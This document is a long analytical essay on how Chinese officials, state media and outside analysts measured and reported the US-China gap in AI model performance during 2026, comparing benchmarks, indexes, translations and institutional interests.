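The two reports come from the same analyst and give the same figure for May. 凤凰网科技's *中美AI性能差距缩至仅6%* (2026), an account of the July report, also mentions the number of Chinese models in the ranking of LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. The article does not give the scores behind the 6 per cent figure.

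The October accounts do give scores. According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), published by the same outlet as Cai's interview, V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The calculation is then

(83.4 − 81.1) / 83.4 = 2.8 per cent,

which rounds to 3. Bloomberg Intelligence very probably calculated the earlier figures in the same way.

A percentage makes more sense here than on Arena, because LiveBench scores start from zero, but its size depends on whether one counts points scored or points lost. V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and the Anthropic model fell 16.6 points short. A newspaper could therefore report that DeepSeek's model scored about 3 per cent lower or that it lost about 14 per cent more points.

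V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, the highest position for any Chinese model since R1. 凤凰网 added that only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. The best Chinese and American scores can be close even when many American models rank near the top. Lea himself warned that such rankings change and that Chinese companies might struggle to make money whatever their rank.

### What *China Daily* reported

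*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), by Cheng Yu, appeared in China Daily on 9 October. It credits the 3 per cent figure to Bloomberg Intelligence and gives the earlier values for May and the start of the year. The article does not mention LiveBench, either score or V4.1 Flash's sixth place, so a reader would take 3 per cent as a measure of AI performance in general. It also leaves out Lea's warning about rankings, which the Chinese-language account had kept.

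"The lowest on record" is true of Bloomberg Intelligence's own series. Further down, Cheng cited Stanford's lower gap of 2.7 per cent from March. The two figures are not comparable, because Stanford's comes from Arena. Taken at face value, they would mean that the gap had grown slightly since the spring, contradicting the headline.

Cheng also quoted Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's institute for AI industry research, as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind, or about one model generation. This is one of the clearest statements that DeepSeek closed most of the gap, but the article gives no test or model comparison to support it. Zhang's estimate of the earlier lag is also longer than Zhou Hongyi's, which was one to one and a half years in November 2023. CAISI's latest estimate of the current lag, from July, was six months.

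The last part of the article is much less triumphant. Yu Xiaohui, by then the former president of CAICT, had said in an earlier interview that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities, which matches the test results CAICT published in January. But Yu saw weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use, and said that incompatible Chinese chips forced developers to spend extra time adapting their models. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, named chips and fundamental AI architecture as areas where China still had to catch up.

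*China Daily* left the science minister's concession out of its reports in March 2023. In October 2026 it included the admissions, but below a headline and opening paragraph about a record-low gap.

### A harder test, eighteen days later

Cheng had supported the story with tests by Artificial Analysis, which at the time placed several Chinese models close to the frontier. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with a new version, and the gap between the leading model and the best Chinese model rose from 3 points to 12.

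The new index combines nine evaluations. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model has to change real software well enough for its maintainer to accept the result. In Terminal-Bench-Science, it carries out scientific research tasks on a computer. Private questions or answers now account for 60 per cent of the index.

| Measure | Best American score | Chinese model and score | Difference | Share of the American score |
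|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, early October | 83.4 | V4.1 Flash, 81.1 | 2.3 | 3% |
| New index, 27 October | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 | 21% |
| New index, 27 October | 58 | V4.1 Flash (an updated version), 32 | 26 | 45% |

The last row is the most striking, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the model behind the 3 per cent claim. It can't have fallen that far behind in three weeks; the tests require different skills. On Terminal-Bench-Science, V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63. On FrontierCode, V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.

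Both tests involve long tasks with tools, one of the weaknesses Yu had named. The index changed the difficulty, secrecy and type of its tasks at the same time. Each change could explain part of the larger gap, but the overall scores don't show which mattered most. CAISI had also found larger gaps on hidden tests, but Artificial Analysis, unlike CAISI, is a private company, and its previous index had provided some of the most favourable evidence for Chinese models.

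In the new index, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, with a score of 67 per cent. Someone who mostly needs answers to short questions could reasonably give more weight to LiveBench. But the 3 per cent figure is a poor guide to the gap in the work that companies now want AI agents to do.

### The November chip rule

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a restriction on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been training their models on Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Under the rule, overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies must get an American licence within 90 days, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

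China's government responded the next day. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and breaking with what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported this in English without adding its own assessment. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and said it harmed Chinese companies' legitimate rights.

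Both ministries described the issue as a matter of trade and law. The commerce ministry did not estimate in its statement how the rule would affect Chinese models. It had good reason not to, since by admitting serious harm it would have shown Washington that the rule was working.

Under the rule, a company that had trained its models in Malaysia could lose much of its computing power without any change in the official total. The 2,185 exaflops that Huang and Zhou reported cover only capacity in China.

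### The gap in December

American companies released stronger models in November, and the gap on the new Artificial Analysis index grew again. In a commentary on 6 December, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 each for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since late October the leading American score had risen by 7 points and the leading Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18, or 28 per cent of the American score.

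Qi, who runs an AI business, acknowledged that the change of index had hurt Chinese models, but thought the new tests might be revealing differences that older ones had missed. Qi also asked whether the American lead was only a matter of release timing. Chinese companies' releases in early December were a first test of this. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported on 8 December that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and MiniMax-M4 scored 47. MiniMax's model only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the top ten no longer included a Chinese model.

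The second article, which the business site 虎嗅网 reposted from a social media account, contrasts the 18-point gap with one of 4 points in January. This comparison exaggerates how much Chinese models had slipped, because the January figure comes from the old index, which still showed a gap of only 3 points when Artificial Analysis replaced it. The gap then appeared to grow by 15 points, of which 9 came from the change of tests and 6 from new models.

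The same article challenges the claim that Chinese models are far cheaper. GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. In August Huang and Zhou had cited GLM as an example of a Chinese model priced at less than 1 per cent of foreign ones. They were comparing the price of access to a model, whereas the index figures are for the cost of a finished task.

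These two commentaries revised the account of a record-low gap, but they come from commercial media and have no official authority. They also use a different index, so they don't correct the 3 per cent figure, which remains an accurate comparison of two LiveBench scores from early October, before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released their November models.

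## Why the assessments differ

By December 2026 Chinese readers had seen estimates of the gap of 3 per cent and, on a harder index, 28 per cent. Such assessments may differ because the people making them followed the evidence, changed their indicators, wrote for different audiences or served their own interests. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

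| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Official statements move with outside measurements, in both directions | Growing confidence while the measured gap widens |
| Indicators | The gap shrinks when a new measure comes in, but much less on a fixed measure | The same trend on every fixed measure |
| Audience | Chinese and English readers get consistently different accounts | Equal confidence in both languages |
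| Interests | The reported gap suits what the writer is asking for | Results that hurt the institution publishing them |

### Outside estimates and official statements

Artificial Analysis reported in 2025 that the US lead had fallen from more than a year to less than three months, as small as it had ever been. It compared OpenAI's o3 with an updated DeepSeek-R1 released that May. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the US security company Recorded Future, estimated that month that China lagged by three to six months. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of lags that ranged from 4 to 14 months.

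Later estimates often covered only part of the field. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking. After Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested that the gap, previously six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five. In November, the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months.

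| Period | Source | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | Epoch AI | 4 to 14, average 7 | Index of many benchmarks |
| May 2025 | Artificial Analysis | Under 3 | Index of seven tests |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 | Users' votes, benchmarks and expert views |
| Most of 2025 | UK AISI, in Clark | 6 to 10 | Hacking, open-weight against closed models |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average | Open-weight against closed models |
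| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 | Nine benchmarks |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | 4 to 7 | Hacking, open-weight against closed models |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | 3 to 5 | One writer's judgement |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 | A warning about the future |

The rows don't form a single series, but the lag clearly shortened between 2023 and the spring of 2025, and Chinese assessments also came to describe a smaller gap. Zhou Hongyi's estimate of one to one and a half years in November 2023 is consistent with the lead of more than a year that Artificial Analysis found for that period. The models' capabilities also gave grounds for the optimism of early 2025.

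After that, the gap on Epoch AI's index grew. In the scores Epoch AI published in 2026, the best Chinese model of July 2025, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was less than 2 points behind the best American one. By the end of December the gap was almost 8 points. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact change is uncertain. In January 2026, CAICT reported its "obvious gap" in reasoning, as one would expect if the institute was following the evidence.

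The claim that the gap "kept narrowing", published in *Qiushi* that April, is harder to judge. Epoch AI's gap was still almost 8 points after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Measured in months, however, the gap had narrowed since December. DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored slightly below o3, which was seven and a half months older, whereas Kimi K2.6 scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which was only five months older. The claim would therefore have been right about the previous four months but probably wrong about the previous nine.

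Officials' statements match the gap between the best US and Chinese models less well. Xi warned of weaknesses in April 2025, when the models were close, and Yin claimed a lead in open-source models in March 2026, when the overall gap was wider. Neither was talking about the gap between the best models, so neither was necessarily wrong. But a reader who judged that gap by their tone would have thought it had narrowed when it had widened.

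In China Daily, Zhang Yaqin put China's lag at two to three years before DeepSeek and two to three months afterwards. The first figure is longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023, and the second is shorter than most later outside estimates, so his account makes DeepSeek's effect look larger than it was.

Americans changed their minds quickly too, so a strong release can evidently cause excitement without any Chinese propaganda. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts that US leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead until Kimi K3 appeared. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that China had "caught up in frontier AI".

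### The choice of measure

In 2023 and 2024, Chinese institutes mostly counted models. Test scores and training costs became prominent in 2025, followed by rankings and downloads of open models in 2026. These measures supplemented model counts, which state media were still celebrating six months after R1.

Tracking the gap on a single leaderboard over time gives mixed results. The LiveBench gap tracked by Bloomberg Intelligence shrank during 2026, but the American lead on Arena had grown in the year after R1. A writer could report that China was progressing rapidly or losing ground, depending on which of these two respectable leaderboards they chose.

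Kimi K3 provides a cleaner test, because each comparison uses the same model and date. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated K3's lag on two indexes. The analyst found the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counted the months since their release.

| Index | Lag behind neighbouring US models | Lag according to the longer trend |
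|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis (the old version) | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index therefore changes the estimate by more than three months. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which did not account for the difficulty of each test. Epoch AI estimates difficulty statistically, much as CAISI does. Epoch's K3 score was preliminary when scaling01 made the comparison, but that does not easily explain such a large difference.

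K3's position varied even more between subjects. It beat the leading American models in Arena's front-end coding test, as Axios reported. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave much less flattering results:

- **Attacking a simulated company network:** K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.
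- **Exploiting flaws in browser software:** K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not see the whole difference.

Changes of indicator can thus explain much of the disagreement between sources, but they don't show that anyone chose an indicator to flatter China. CAICT's results became less favourable to China when it moved from counting models to testing them. Ministers prefer open-source rankings, which do favour China. It is reasonable to infer that they chose these rankings partly for this reason, though none has explained the choice.

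### Chinese and English versions

If Chinese officials and editors boasted to foreigners but were candid with Chinese readers, what they told the two audiences about the same subject should differ.

| Occasion | Chinese text | English text | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang on ChatGPT, March 2023 | MOST's newspaper kept the admission of a lag | CGTN and *Global Times* kept it; *China Daily* left it out | English, in one outlet |
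| R1, February 2025 | *People's Daily* overseas edition: "close to" (接近于) o1, according to DeepSeek | Xinhua: "on par", without attribution | English |
| Xi at the Politburo, April 2025 | A "leap", with weaknesses | An "advancement", with weaknesses | Chinese |
| Shen and Dong's article, August 2026 | The official stage of "running alongside" | "Parallel technological progress" | Chinese |

The four cases are evenly split. The R1 comparison is also imperfect, because it involves two newsrooms and the overseas edition of *People's Daily* is for Chinese readers abroad.

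Other texts also break the expected pattern. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, an English article in *China Daily*, Zhou (2025) relayed the chatbot's statement that China had become a "parallel runner" and its warning against being swayed by labels. MEMRI, an American group that monitors foreign media and is often critical of China, collected commentary from inside the country celebrating DeepSeek's release. MEMRI picks striking examples, so its collection shows that such commentary existed but not how common it was.

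In March 2026, Li Zheng of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, said that the United States held the advantage in frontier AI innovation. He was speaking at a round table held by the *Global Times*, a newspaper known for nationalism, and Huanqiu published the remark in Chinese. It was one of the plainest admissions of a US lead. Yet that October *China Daily* printed Yu Xiaohui's doubts about Chinese models' reasoning and originality for foreign readers.

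State-linked accounts also promoted DeepSeek to both Chinese and foreign audiences. Business Recorder's *Chinese state-linked accounts hyped DeepSeek AI launch ahead of US stock rout* describes Graphika's finding that they posted on X, Facebook and Instagram, and on the Chinese services Toutiao and Weibo.

A statement's position in a text is a better guide to its frankness than its language. CAICT, Nankai University's researchers and *China Daily* all put their frankest admissions deep in the text, where many readers never reach them. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and newspapers everywhere put their most striking claim first.

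### Interests and media guidance

Writers' estimates match their interests fairly well. Those who wanted public investment, such as Huang Zhuo and Zhou Ding, described shortages, and Zhou Hongyi's estimates changed to suit what he was arguing for at the time.

However, institutional interests do little to explain why CAICT found a gap in reasoning, because they could also have explained a finding of parity. A wish for more testing and investment can explain the gap, but its ministry's wish for good results would have explained parity.

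Statements that go against a clear interest, such as Tang Jie's warning that the gap might be widening and CAISI's praise for GLM-5.2, are more useful. They are good reason to think that interests influence assessments but do not fully determine them.

Newspapers are a different case because the state can tell them what to print. According to China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025), the Party's practice of "guiding public opinion" (舆论导向) grew out of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Besides deleting unwanted news, officials can limit journalists' access to events and order the media to emphasise particular points. In the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak, for example, the internet regulator ordered news websites to use only material the government had published, according to ProPublica's *Leaked Documents Show How China's Army of Paid Internet Trolls Helped Censor*.

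China's 2017 national AI plan also called for publicity about the country's progress to build public enthusiasm, according to Recorded Future. The plan came out five years before ChatGPT and did not specify how newspapers should describe the gap with the United States.

No order on how to cover DeepSeek, or how to describe the size of the gap, seems to have leaked. Graphika found that diplomats, embassies and state media all promoted DeepSeek within days of R1's release. An instruction would explain this, but so would many officials sharing a story that made their country look good. The nearly identical sentence about "pure deep learning" in three outlets suggests copying, which could also happen without an instruction.

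The newspapers were probably not under a strict order to present China as level with the United States, since *Global Times* published Li's remark and *China Daily* published Yu's. General encouragement to report successes fits the evidence better, because it would affect headlines and the choice of stories but still let experts mention weaknesses. The newspapers' internal instructions are not public, so this is an inference from what they printed.

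Interests also affect what Americans disclose. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that neither the two governments nor the companies have much reason to reveal their progress or constraints. In May 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has supported tighter chip controls on China, put the country six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). UK AISI later put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind. The estimates may differ because Amodei was describing only the most dangerous abilities, but his support for tighter controls is a reason to treat his estimate with caution.

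### Models that outsiders cannot test

Almost all of these measurements compare released models. A laboratory may have a stronger model for months before anyone outside it, Chinese or foreign, can test the model.

AI companies can use a model internally months before the public gets one as capable, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use the model from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it through a programme called Project Glasswing on 7 April. Fable 5, which went on general release in June, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, while scaling01 estimated 161 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore had a model roughly as capable as Fable 5 about three and a half months before the public did.

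Whether this makes the usual figures too small depends on both sides' delays. If American companies hold a model for *a* months before release and Chinese companies hold theirs for *c* months, then

lag between laboratories = lag between released models + *a* − *c*.

If the public lag is five months, and American companies wait three and a half months before releasing a model while Chinese companies wait one, the laboratories are seven and a half months apart. If both sides wait equally long, the public figure is correct. scaling01 thinks that American companies test for safety more thoroughly and that legal uncertainty makes them hold back their strongest models, which would make their wait longer than that of Chinese companies. But nobody has published good figures for how long Chinese companies wait, and one case is not enough to establish how long American companies do.

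The lag is usually measured by how long ago American models reached China's present level, which also doesn't show how long China will take to reach the present American level. Based on trends in July 2026, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That is about twice K3's lag by the usual measure on the same index, although such forecasts depend heavily on the trend continuing.

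No Chinese ministry or state institute seems to have published an estimate of what American companies have not released. CAICT came closest in January 2026, when it listed the computing clusters that xAI and OpenAI were building and predicted how fast such clusters would grow. It did not estimate what models those clusters might produce. Tang Jie's warning about closed American models concerned the same problem, but he was speaking for himself.

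An institute could estimate the gap, with wide margins of error, from the size of American clusters, past relationships between computing power and test scores, and the dates that companies disclose for internal use of their models. The estimate might be unwelcome because it would probably make the gap look larger, and officials may prefer to keep such work secret. The lack of a published estimate therefore doesn't mean that nobody in the Chinese government has made one.

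JPMorganChase reports that some people in China have called Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek". They thus recognised that an American company could also reveal unexpected progress.

Recorded Future compares today's uncertainty with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had inaccurate information about Soviet missiles. Satellite photographs provided reliable data by 1961. Photographs can also show a data centre, but not how good the model inside it is.

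### Adoption as the goal

The best defence of the Chinese assessments is that the frontier gap may not be Chinese policymakers' main concern. If their aim is to make factories, hospitals and offices more productive, a cheap model five months behind the frontier could serve them better than an expensive one at the frontier. Counts of users and industrial projects would then be sensible measures of success.

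A Chinese writer could admit a specific lag in frontier models and still consider China's strategy sound. Among outside observers, JPMorganChase contrasts an American bet on the strongest models with a Chinese bet on wide deployment, and Recorded Future judged that the spread of AI, more than its invention, would very likely decide which country gains most from it. In Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), Luo Zhiheng, the chief economist of a Chinese brokerage, put the United States about seven months ahead in frontier models but argued that the lasting contest was over growth and productivity.

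At the *Global Times* round table, contributors discussed a popular comparison in which Americans treat AI as oil, to extract for profit, and the Chinese treat it as water, to spread as widely as possible. Li said China also sought breakthroughs, but wanted to make AI "broader and more practical" (更广更实) as well as stronger. Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies, another state think tank, cited the growth in China's daily token use from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026.

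A 1,400-fold increase is remarkable, though some of it must come from reasoning models, which use many more tokens to answer a question. Zhang gave no American figure, so the increase cannot be compared with growth in the United States.

The 2017 plan already called for AI applications across the economy, and officials issued the "AI Plus" policy when Chinese models were closer to the frontier than they had been in 2023, so planners did not invent the goal of adoption to excuse a lag. But the 2017 plan also aimed for world-leading theory and technology by 2030, and according to Caixin's summary of Luo's article, the current Five-Year Plan calls for exploring paths to artificial general intelligence. The official texts therefore don't support treating adoption as a replacement for reaching the frontier.

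A comparison based on adoption would not necessarily favour China either. CCID's staff wrote in 2024 that China was well behind developed countries in applying AI, and by CAICT's figures its rate of cloud use was less than half the American rate. Recorded Future found it unclear in which country AI had spread further, though China led in AI patents in many industries. Officials who want China to be judged on adoption would need comparable figures for both countries, such as the share of firms that use AI regularly and how much it adds to their output.

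The frontier gap also matters more for some purposes than for others. A manufacturer can often wait a few months for a better planning tool, but the network protecting its factory may face attackers who already have the strongest model. K3's hacking results suggest that a model several months behind can fail every time to take over a target that a frontier model takes over in about half of its attempts.
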